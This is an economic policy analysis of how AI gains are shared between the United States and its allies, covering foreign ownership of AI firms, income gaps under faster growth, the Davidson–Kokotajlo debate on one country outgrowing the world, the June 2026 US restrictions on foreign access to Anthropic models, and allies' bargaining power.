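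This is not much for most countries once it is divided among them. The table is based on the illustrative assumption that American AI companies eventually earn $1 trillion a year after tax. The Canadian share is a rough estimate, and the Norwegian share is the fund's approximate stake in large American technology companies.

| Owners | Share of profits | Profits a year | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
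| United States | 82% | $820 billion | $2,400 |
| Canada | 1.5–2% | $15–20 billion | $360–480 |
| Norway | 1.3% | $13 billion | $2,300 |

The average Norwegian would have nearly as large a claim on American AI as the average American. Norway's claim would be more evenly spread, because the Norwegian state owns the fund, while rich households own most American shares. A country without such savings would get much less. In the $100 example, if the seller made a $30 profit, Canadian shareholders would receive 45 to 60 cents, compared with the $50 that Canada gains from using the service.

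Savers could not buy shares in the leading AI developers until recently. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $380 billion in early 2026. It first sold shares to the public in November 2026, raising $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO* (2026). Pension savers who rely on index funds therefore missed a roughly 24-fold rise in the company's valuation after March 2025, though part of that rise came from new investment.

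Some foreign institutions invested early in Anthropic. Singapore's sovereign fund GIC is one of its largest investors, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). The early stakes of GIC and Baillie Gifford, an Edinburgh investment firm, are worth roughly 15 times what they paid, according to Faisal's *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (2026). Ontario's teachers' pension fund also bought shares in 2025. Norway's fund could not invest in the same way, because its rules mostly bar it from unlisted companies.

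The listing offered outsiders shares worth about 5% of Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organised by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust can choose most of the directors. A foreign fund that buys shares therefore gets a claim on Anthropic's profits but no real say in whom the company serves or what it charges.

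Owning AI shares can also work as insurance. If AI takes business away from a country's workers and makes the developers rich, the shares pay out when the country needs the money. If AI disappoints, the shares fall, but the workers keep their jobs. The insurance is weaker if AI share prices crash and drag down the whole economy. Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's fund, said in August 2026 that a fall in the value of the big AI companies would hit it very hard, and noted that shares fell by 80% in the crash that began in 1929 (Digi.no, *Tangen*, 2026, in Norwegian). In September the fund's manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, wrote to Norway's finance ministry about the risks (*Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index*, 2026).

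Foreign owners' returns also depend on American tax law. The tax increase that Congress dropped in 2025 would have applied to dividends paid to investors from the targeted countries, and an early version would have ended the tax exemption for sovereign funds. Pension savers could therefore have lost money if their government taxed American AI companies.

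## What happens to the gap if the leader's growth speeds up

In the OECD and IMF models, AI adds at most about one percentage point a year to American growth. Some people in the AI industry expect growth of 10% to 20% a year once machines can do most work. If they are right, a delay in using new technology could leave a neighbour far behind the leader, though the same delay costs it little today.

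### A fixed delay

Suppose a neighbour always reaches the leader's productivity ten years late. The gap between them is then ten years of the leader's growth:

leader's income ÷ neighbour's income = (1 + leader's growth rate)^(delay in years)

| Leader's growth a year | Ratio with a 10-year delay | With a 5-year delay | With a 2-year delay | Delay that keeps the ratio at 1.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
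| 2% | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 10 years |
| 10% | 2.59 | 1.61 | 1.21 | about 2 years |
| 20% | 6.19 | 2.49 | 1.44 | about 1 year |

The neighbour still becomes much richer. Say the leader's income per head is 100 and the neighbour's is 82 when the leader's growth jumps from 2% to 10%, and the neighbour's growth makes the same jump ten years later. Their incomes are 259 and 100 after ten years, and 673 and 259 after 20. The neighbour's income more than triples over the 20 years, whereas growth of 2% would have raised it by less than half, but the neighbour never closes the wider gap.

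Faster growth in the leading country widens the gap if its neighbours adopt new technology late. Canadian output per hour was 71% of the American level in 2022, which is roughly what a 17-year delay would produce at 2% growth. If Canada is 17 years behind on the same path, American growth of 10% would eventually push that figure down to about 20%. If Canadian firms instead get new technology at the same time as American firms but produce 29% less with it, the figure would stay at 71% however fast the United States grew. The computer boom suggests that rich neighbours have mostly produced less with the same technology, though part of the gap was probably a delay while firms reorganised.

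### How fast growth could become

Many economists doubt that growth will speed up this much. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out three scenarios for the United States. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. A ten-year delay would then leave the leader 1.28 times as rich as its neighbour instead of 1.22 times.

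In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces much of the disagreement between the two groups to "weak links", the steps in production that hold up all the others. If a house takes 40 hours of drawings and permits and 60 hours of building, an AI that does the paperwork instantly only cuts the total from 100 hours to 60. Coey discusses a paper on weak links by the economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which output is only about 4% higher by 2040.

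Weak links matter less as machines take over the remaining steps. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* adds several obstacles to a simulated economy, including cautious investors and workers who can't switch to new tasks. The economy still grows explosively around the point where AI can do all economically valuable work. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about whether, and how soon, machines will do nearly all work, including physical work.

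### A period of detachment

*The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from the American philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI speeds up growth in the leading economies for a while and that poorer countries get the same boost some years later. Income gaps then widen during what the essay calls the "detachment window", because the leading economies speed up first.

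Rafael Latham-Proença's essay models an economy as a long list of tasks. Firms give a task to a machine once the machine costs less than a person. As machines get cheaper, they take over more tasks and growth speeds up, from 2% a year at the start to 18% when machines do every task. The essay assumes that this takes 15 years.

The delay comes from differences in costs. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. Replacing a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000 saves $15,000 a year, but replacing one in Malawi who costs $2,000 loses $48,000. Poorer countries also pay higher interest rates, and many lack reliable electricity and experienced managers. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, the technical note to the essay, turns these differences into a number of years:

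delay = time for machine costs to halve × log₂(follower's machine-to-labour cost ratio ÷ leader's ratio)

If machine costs halve every three years and a country's cost ratio is ten times less favourable than the leader's, the delay is about ten years. The gap that results is:

income without the delay ÷ income with it = e^(rise in annual growth × delay)

If growth rises by 16 percentage points and the gains arrive after a ten-year delay, people in low- and middle-income countries outside China would have about a fifth (1/e^1.6) of the income they would have had with no delay. By the note's formulas, their average income would still rise from $4,200 to about $22,000 in 25 years, compared with about $8,000 without AI.

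Mexico is the only neighbouring economy that the essay covers. The next table applies the same formulas to smaller cost disadvantages.

| Machine-to-labour cost ratio, compared with the leader's | Delay | Income without the delay, relative to income with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as high | 1.8 years | 1.3 |
| 3 times as high | 4.8 years | 2.1 |
| 10 times as high | 10 years | 5 |

Britain, Canada and Japan have high wages, cheap credit and reliable power, so they probably belong near the top row. Mexico has lower wages and more expensive credit, so it probably falls between the other two rows. Even the top row is a large loss, since income 1.3 times lower leaves a country about a quarter poorer than it could have been.

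The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumptions. The 18% comes from a simulation by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which people end up investing 56% of output, more than twice the usual share in rich countries. If machines took over only half the tasks people do now, growth would peak at 7.7% and a ten-year delay would produce a gap of about 1.8.

The fall in machine costs that speeds up the leader's growth also lets a poorer country afford the machines sooner. If costs halved every 18 months, a tenfold disadvantage would mean a delay of five years, and the gap would be about 2.2. Latham-Proença acknowledges that a very fast takeoff is hard to combine with a long delay. But the poorer country would still have to build power lines and reorganise firms, so some of the delay would probably remain.

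### Objections to the essay

Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, thought the model was too optimistic about the followers. Many countries never finished adopting earlier technologies, and much of the world still doesn't have full access to electricity. The few countries that did catch up used low wages to win export business and reinvested what they earned. If AI automates that low-wage work, other countries could lose this way of catching up. Latham-Proença agreed that the model was probably too optimistic and said that correcting it would strengthen the essay's main point. Mexico has followed a version of this route, so the objection applies to it more than to Canada or Ireland.

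There are other reasons the gap might be smaller. AI might itself speed up adoption, for example by advising a Nigerian chemical plant that can't find enough engineers. Latham-Proença finds this hopeful, but not enough to overcome the cost of machines and the lack of power and skills. Faster growth in rich countries could also raise demand for poorer countries' exports. Latham-Proença expects this to help mainly with minerals, energy and tourism, because automated factories in the leading economies would outcompete industries such as Ethiopian garment-making. Canada would benefit from the demand for energy and minerals.

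The most serious objection to the argument in Coefficient Giving's essay is that AI might automate office work and leave most physical work to people. The essay concedes that its argument would then matter much less, because poorer countries could specialise in physical goods. For rich neighbours, the result would depend on whether they mainly sell goods or services.

The model also leaves out trade, migration, capital flows and the ownership of AI companies, each of which could widen or narrow the gap. Nor does it determine what happens after 25 years. If the boost fades, the followers' growth slows later than the leader's, and the gap closes. If growth stays high everywhere, the gap stays the same, and if growth keeps accelerating, the gap keeps widening. Followers could catch up while growth was still high if later gains came from ideas anyone can copy, but not if they came from machines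 that someone has to buy.

### Could the leader outgrow everyone else?

Tom Davidson takes the case of accelerating growth further in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which Davidson describes as speculative. Under ordinary growth, a country eight times as large as another stays eight times as large if both grow at the same rate. But once AI can do all mental and physical work, a country can turn its output into more AI and robot workers, which produce more output to reinvest. Its growth rate then rises as it gets bigger, which economists call superexponential growth.

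In a simple model, each country's growth rate is proportional to its output. Suppose the leader starts eight times as large as its neighbour and grows 3% in the first year, while the neighbour grows about 0.4%. After 30 years, the leader's output is ten times its starting level and the neighbour's is only 13% higher, so the leader is about 71 times as large. Output in this model soon becomes infinite, so the model can only describe growth before some physical limit slows it down.

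Trade weakens the argument that a leader whose growth speeds up will pull further ahead. If Britain and the United States trade freely, British firms can buy what American growth produces, and the two countries grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading and every country had similar AI, the rest of the world could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest without trade.

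Davidson thinks AI could lift the United States above half of world output, because Britain's share grew eightfold between 1500 and 1900. A similar rise relative to the rest of the world would take the American share to about 70%. The British precedent is a weak guide, since Britain started from 1% and took four centuries. But the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so as a bloc they could outgrow the rest without any such rise.

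No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on specialist suppliers in several countries. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, so a government that wanted dominance might accept the loss. It could also cut its trade ties gradually and avoid an outright fall in output.

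Davidson considers the spread of technology a much stronger objection. Copying is easier than inventing, and Chinese companies have already reproduced American training methods. American AI companies would also want to sell abroad, because much of the world's labour, machinery and raw materials is there. An American AI system might, for example, tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots. The robots would be in Germany regardless of who gained most from them. If several AI companies competed for the factory's business, its owners could keep most of the gains, but a single AI company could take most of them by charging a monopoly price.

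Davidson therefore concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world only by deliberately stopping its technology from spreading. The US government would have to block sales that made American companies richer. Davidson thinks the United States and its allies would most likely do this together against authoritarian countries. Japan and Britain might then belong to the fast-growing group, but the group could later shut out some of its own members too. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments might prevent that.

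Economic size would not automatically give the leader control over other countries. Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment's paper on middle powers, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Russia's nuclear weapons prevent the United States from dominating it. Canada, Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons of their own.

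### Whether copying can keep up

In an online exchange, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, disagreed with Davidson about copying. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, had already argued that a project could pull away from its rivals even if AI improved gradually. He later found a mistake in that argument and revised it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, which holds that the lead a project needs gets shorter as progress speeds up. A 30-year lead might have been enough during the industrial age, and four months to three years might be enough with advanced AI.

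In reply to Davidson, Kokotajlo argued that people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If AI made the leader's technology improve 100 times faster, foreign engineers would still need months or years to copy a new product, and by then it would be obsolete. Leaks would also become rarer, because AI systems would do the secret work and few people would know the details. Kokotajlo thought even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world this way, provided it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

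Davidson answered that the copiers would have AI too and would start with a finished product to study, so there is no obvious reason for AI to speed up inventing more than copying. Kokotajlo agreed that technology would spread almost 100 times faster if Germany, France and Brazil had AI as good as the leader's, but expected the leader to be the only one with such systems for months or longer.

At 100 times the normal speed, a six-month lead equals 50 years of ordinary progress, and Davidson accepted that German firms using a six-month-old Chinese model might be too slow to catch up. But Davidson expected rapid software progress to end at some point. Germany could then buy AI about as good as the leader's and catch up while the leader was still building factories. Kokotajlo expected the leader's robots and factories to multiply while its software was still improving, which would leave no pause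 for Germany to catch up.

Davidson noted that output from an American-run factory in Germany counts towards German GDP, and that the German government could tax it. Kokotajlo agreed that the taxes could be substantial if the leader allowed them, but compared such factories to the mines and railways that European colonisers built abroad.

### Could a company like ASML hold out?

The Dutch company ASML makes the machines chipmakers need for the most advanced chips. Davidson used it as an example of a foreign firm with something the leader can't easily replace. A company with far better AI than anyone else would still want ASML's machines and know-how. If the AI company offered too little, ASML could wait six months and deal with whichever AI company came second.

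Kokotajlo suggested that the AI company could get around this by stealing ASML's data, buying the firm, outbidding it for its suppliers or bribing its staff. Kokotajlo also thought few other suppliers could hold out as well as ASML, since many firms make robots, parts and raw materials and would struggle to act together.

Davidson replied that companies like ASML already defend themselves against hackers, keep important data offline and rely on knowledge in their employees' heads. Even with the same suppliers, an AI company would need many months to reproduce equipment that took years to build. But Davidson conceded that ASML would lose its bargaining power if the leading AI company could hold its rivals back for years, for example by sabotaging them, because ASML would then have nobody else to sell to.

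In this argument, a neighbour's bargaining power depends on having a second AI supplier as well as its own chokepoint. That supplier can be unfriendly and less capable, as long as it isn't too far behind.

### What would help settle the disagreement

The best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. How much that delay matters depends on how fast technology is advancing. At 10% growth, a four-month delay in the whole economy would cost only about 3% of income. If AI were advancing technology 100 times faster than normal, four months would equal 33 years of progress at the normal rate. Kokotajlo's view would gain support if the lead stayed at four months or grew while AI companies automated more of their research and progress accelerated. Davidson's would gain support if rivals matched each new model faster and faster.

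A company's incentive to sell its best AI systems abroad depends on what else it sells. Davidson notes that a company selling only AI has little reason to stop a German firm from using it to copy American products. A company that also makes those products has a strong reason to refuse. Useful indicators include how many suppliers have comparable models, whether their contracts forbid customers from copying the suppliers' other products, and how long developers use a new model themselves before selling it. A developer that keeps its best model for itself gains a head start even if no government restricts exports. Government restrictions could matter as much as any of these factors.

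**How soon physical production limits growth.** Davidson calculated how fast a single AI company's capital would have to grow to overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion of machines, buildings and other productive capital. If the company started with $1 trillion and had nine months before its rivals caught up, its capital would have to double every month. Davidson estimated that capital would double in about a year in the period just after AI matches people at all work, which would leave the company with less than $2 trillion after nine months. Davidson later came to find faster doubling more plausible, because the company would have much better AI by the time it started, but would still bet against it.

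*The industrial explosion* argues that if physical production speeds up quickly, a country that leads in AI and robotics could soon gain a decisive economic and military advantage. If software advances quickly while construction and manufacturing continue at about their present pace, the leader will run short of equipment, power and materials, and neighbours that sell these could charge more for them. Useful evidence on which is more likely would include how quickly countries add electricity, chip factories and working robots, and how much of the work of making robots can be done by other robots.

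## Dependence on foreign access to frontier models

Davidson thinks a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only by stopping its own technology from spreading. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's newest models for 18 days. Officials cited cybersecurity, and nothing suggests they wanted to slow other economies. But the order showed how quickly Washington can cut off its neighbours, including allies.

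### The 2026 restrictions

In early April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company kept it off general sale. The programme aimed to let defenders repair their software before attackers got similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and all are American. Leicht writes in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that no foreign company or government was on the initial list. When Anthropic wanted to expand the list, Washington intervened, citing security and a shortage of computing capacity.

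On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a Financial Times list of 14 of the countries. The list includes Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea but not Britain, Ireland or Mexico, though it is incomplete.

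A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and anyone could buy it, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Mythos 5 came out two months after the April preview, which some accounts mistakenly call Mythos 5.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its AI models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

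Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court over AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic called the Amazon finding narrow and said other companies' models could find the same software flaws (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)).

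On 26 June Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic restored it only to some American organisations, and Fable 5 remained unavailable. On the same day OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 partners, according to The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*. Winter-Levy and two co-authors write that the government barred OpenAI from a public release, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the limit as a government request, which the company accepted while objecting to such limits as a long-term practice.

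The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The government later dropped its limits on GPT-5.6 too.

| Dates in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| From early April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| From 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 9–12 June | Fable 5 | Anyone |
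| 9–12 June | Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers |
| From 26 June | Mythos 5 | Approved American organisations |
| From 26 June | GPT-5.6 | About 20 partners at first |
| From 1 July | Fable 5 | Anyone |

### How allies fared

The United States applied the licence requirement to every foreign person, whatever their purpose, including those from its closest allies. The law firm Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement also covered the people defending allied countries' networks, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

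Britain asked for an exemption. A source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, and officials indicated that any relaxation would probably apply to all countries, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The relaxation for Fable 5 did apply to all countries, but American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners on 30 June.

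The episode is weaker evidence of a deliberate policy of putting Americans first. American customers also lost both models, because of a practical problem that Anthropic could solve. If AI companies start checking passports as banks do, a future order could cut off foreigners while Americans kept access. The next ban might therefore be worse for allies than this one and easier for Washington to keep in place.

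Every other Anthropic model stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, which had been the company's best widely available model until three days before the ban. Fable 5 had been on sale so briefly that few firms could have come to depend on it. Anthropic apologised for the disruption but did not quantify it, and the European Commission said only that it was looking at the practical consequences.

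A rough calculation suggests that ordinary businesses lost little. Suppose a programmer in Dublin gets 30% more done with Opus 4.8 than without AI, and 35% more with Fable 5. The ban covered 12 working days, so the programmer lost the equivalent of 0.6 of a day's work. Without any American model or substitute for as long, the loss would have been 4.2 days. The largest losses probably fell on cyber defenders and on firms that had built a product around the new model. One American customer with employees in Canada sued the government on 23 June.

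### What allied governments said

The European Commission objected mainly that the US export controls on Anthropic did not distinguish between partners and rivals. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described Europe as an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

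Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said of the U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong to "just accept this" and not diversify (Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026)). Eight days before the ban, Carney had launched a $2.3 billion national AI strategy that already listed dependence on foreign cloud providers as a vulnerability, according to TNW's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. The strategy also aims to raise the share of Canadian businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. If most of those businesses choose American models, meeting the target will make Canada more dependent.

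The G7 leaders met in France from 15 to 17 June and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give approved countries or companies access to advanced American models. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that wider access was in Washington's interest, because nobody would buy American AI that might stop working at any moment. Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that Macron expected progress within weeks. The leaders' joint statement only asked officials and regulators to study the effects of frontier AI.

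### The layers of dependence

A firm that uses an AI model also depends on the computers that run it, the chips inside them, and the systems staff use to log in and pay. American companies are strong in all of these, but a firm can replace some much faster than others. The times in the table are rough estimates for a medium-sized company in a rich country.

| Layer | Who controls it | Effect of a cut-off | Time to switch |
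|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | AI tools stop at once | Hours for a chatbot, weeks for tested agents |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | AI stops, often along with the firm's own software and data | Months |
| Chips | Nvidia (design), TSMC in Taiwan (manufacture) | Installed chips keep working, but expansion stops | Years to build an alternative |
| Identity systems | Microsoft, Google, Okta | Staff can't log in | Weeks or months |
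| Payment cards | Visa, Mastercard | Card payments fail | Days to pay suppliers by bank transfer, longer for shoppers |

Models are the easiest layer to replace because most of them take instructions in ordinary language. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, Anthropic now automatically passes it to Opus 4.8, and a customer could set up a similar switch to another company's model. An agent that handles insurance claims is harder to move because the insurer has to check its decisions again.

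Changing the model often leaves the other layers unchanged. Anthropic sells through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, and Amazon's cloud business also offered GPT-5.6 to the first partners. A Canadian bank that switched from Claude to GPT-5.6 on Amazon's cloud would have a new AI supplier but would still depend on Amazon. Even a Chinese open-weight model often runs on an American company's computers. The bank could avoid depending on those companies' computers only by running the model on its own machines or a local provider's, and only if it or the provider already had the chips.

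Moving to another cloud takes longer because the bank's records and software have to move too. The EU's Data Act allows up to two months' notice and then normally 30 days for the move, or up to seven months if 30 days isn't technically possible. These limits depend on the supplier's cooperation, but a sudden ban might give the customer no time to copy anything.

American law also applies to American cloud companies' data centres in Europe. *Statement on export controls for Anthropic Fable 5*, by the pan-European political party Volt Europa, points to laws that let US authorities obtain data held by American companies abroad. This is a different risk from a cut-off, but both follow from American ownership, so locating the data centre in Europe removes neither.

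Payment and identity systems matter mainly because a government can use them against particular people, and less for AI itself. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who lives and works in Europe, has described losing accounts with American companies and the use of Visa and Mastercard after the United States sanctioned him in 2025. A whole allied country is very unlikely to face such sanctions, but its officials might.

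### The frontier premium in late 2026

The harm from a ban on American models depends on what else a neighbour can use, so it grows with the frontier premium. The best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, lag the frontier by an average of four months across many tests, but the gap can be much larger or smaller for a particular job.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 found in Amazon's test, and that every model Anthropic tried could produce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and by its own account the task was easy. The result shows that blocking foreigners from Fable 5 did little to keep this skill from them, but it doesn't show that Kimi K2.7 was close to Mythos 5 at hard tasks.

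Prices also give some idea of what buyers will pay for the newest model. OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) and $30 per million output tokens for Sol, its best GPT-5.6 model. A smaller model, Terra, performed about as well as the previous generation and cost half as much, so a firm that could manage with that quality could halve its bill. Open-weight models put further downward pressure on the price of older capabilities, because any cloud company can host them.

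The price of even the most closely held abilities can fall quickly. Mythos Preview cost $125 per million output tokens in April. By late June, OpenAI found that Sol performed about as well on one test of exploiting software flaws, using around a third as many output tokens. At list prices, Sol's output for that test cost roughly a twelfth as much as Mythos Preview's had less than three months earlier. But this competition was between two American companies, and foreign customers had no general access to either model at the time. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

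Leicht doubts that followers can stay this close. Training a competitive model needs ever more computing power, and Leicht thinks Chinese companies are starting to abandon open release. If they stopped releasing open models, a neighbour could keep using the last one it had downloaded, but that model would fall further and further behind the frontier.

### What a delay costs

For most work, being a few months behind matters little. If an older model translates a contract accurately, a better one adds nothing except perhaps speed. At 2% growth a year, a four-month delay across a whole economy lowers income by less than 1%, though this loss rises sharply if growth speeds up, as calculated earlier.

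A delay in getting a newer model does more harm when the user is competing against someone who already has it. Suppose a bank's software has 100 serious flaws, and its engineers find and fix 80 of them using an older model. Attackers with the same model will mostly look for flaws the bank has already fixed. But attackers with a newer model that also finds 15 of the remaining 20 can exploit those. The bank is then less safe, even though its own model is no worse than before. Leicht gives financial trading and services sold on a large scale as other examples of direct competition between AI systems.

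Early access to Mythos Preview gave American organisations a head start of about two months, during which Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic says that checking and repairing the flaws now takes longer than finding them, so an organisation that starts two months late may stay exposed for much longer than that.

Allies still gained something from the American head start. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes its software, a hospital in Toronto gets the fix in the next update. A German bank's own payment software did not benefit until the bank or its supplier could use a comparable model. The loss was therefore greatest for software that only allied countries use, and Leicht's worry that a permanent two-month lag would compound applies best to that software.

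A British fund could lose money if it got access to a frontier model even days after an American competitor, because the American fund would find mispriced shares first. A country's total loss depends on how much of its income comes from this kind of competition. London's financial firms have more at stake than Mexico's car factories, at least until manufacturers use frontier models to design their products.

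### Why Washington restricts access, and why it sells

The US has both restricted and promoted AI exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that limited exports of advanced AI chips country by country and controlled the weights (trained parameters) of the best closed models. It exempted 18 close partners from the chip limits, including Canada, Britain, Ireland, Japan and South Korea, but not Mexico or Poland. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was scrapping the rule, saying it stifled American innovation. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications, partly so that allies wouldn't turn to rival suppliers.

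The June 2026 order conflicted with that programme and was blunter than the Biden rule, since it had no list of trusted countries. It covered the use of a model that never left American computers, unlike chips and weights, which companies send abroad.

The government's legal power to do this is doubtful. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software wasn't an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which implies that some lawmakers thought it lacked the power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly points out that a customer sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code.

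The department's best reply is that a rival could use distillation, sending a model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Enough access might then amount to handing over the technology. But export rules already let companies share finished software with foreigners inside the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the original code from it. The same reasoning seems to protect access to a model.

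Legal doubts give an ally little protection in the short run. S&P Global quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, as saying that the department can send such a letter without formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Anthropic complied the same evening. The customer sued 11 days later, and the government lifted the order within a week of the lawsuit.

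Misuse and distillation are reasons to vet all customers, wherever they are. A criminal in the United States can misuse a model as easily as one in Japan, and a company that wants to copy a model can use an American address to conceal where it is. Blocking all foreign customers is faster than vetting each one, which may explain its use in an emergency. But if the concern is misuse, approving reliable foreign banks and power companies would address most of it.

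Scarce computing capacity creates a more direct conflict between American and allied customers. If Anthropic can serve 100 large customers and 120 want the model, 20 have to wait. The company would probably raise its price and sell to whoever paid most, including foreigners. A government worried about American firms or its own agencies could have them served first. According to Leicht, President Trump's executive order of 2 June already gives the government exclusive access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before release, though the arrangement is voluntary.

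The United States benefits greatly from selling AI abroad. An 18-day halt to all foreign sales would cost Anthropic about $1.1 billion at its revenue for the third quarter of 2026, if a third of that revenue still comes from other countries, as it did in 2025. Foreign revenue helps pay for the next model. Foreign customers who build their systems around American AI also give Washington influence, and Chinese suppliers don't get their business.

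Whether a ban is worthwhile for the United States depends partly on the size of the frontier premium. When a Korean company can switch to a Chinese model four months behind, a ban loses the American seller a customer and withholds very little. Winter-Levy and two co-authors expect harsher restrictions if progress is fast and the gap grows, because the United States would have more to protect and buyers would have no comparable alternative. Neighbours would therefore be most likely to lose access when the loss would harm them most.

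American companies can also withhold a model without a ban. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models for dangers, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations got early access, while the EU's cybersecurity agency was given the older Mythos 5. Anthropic has not publicly explained its decision. British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American AI companies.

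## What smaller allies can bargain with

When the American government cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, allied governments could do little except ask it to reverse the decision. But several of them have things the United States wants, such as chip-making machines, memory chips, electricity and military bases. Their bargaining power depends on what each side would be left with if talks failed.

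### Bargaining by fallbacks

Suppose a deal between an ally and the leading country is worth 100 to them together. The leader supplies its best AI models, and the ally supplies customers, power and components. Without the deal, the ally would use older models, which is worth 20 to it, and the leader would sell to other countries, which is worth 50. The deal therefore creates a surplus of 30. If they split the surplus evenly, the ally gets 20 + 15 = 35 and the leader gets 50 + 15 = 65.

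If the ally finds a better alternative and its fallback rises to 40, the surplus shrinks to 10 but the ally gets 45. If it instead owns an input the leader needs, so that the leader's fallback drops to 20, the surplus is 60 and the ally gets 50. With an even split, the general rule is:

ally's share = half the value of the deal + half of (ally's fallback − leader's fallback)

| Situation | Ally's fallback | Leader's fallback | Ally gets | Leader gets |
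|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 50 | 35 | 65 |
| Ally finds a better alternative | 40 | 50 | 45 | 55 |
| Ally owns an input the leader needs | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Ally has both | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Ally owns the input, but the leader can retaliate | −20 | 20 | 30 | 70 |

In the last row, the leader can impose tariffs or end military cooperation if the ally refuses to supply the input. A breakdown in bargaining would then hurt the ally more than the leader, so the ally ends up with less than if it had no special input to withhold.

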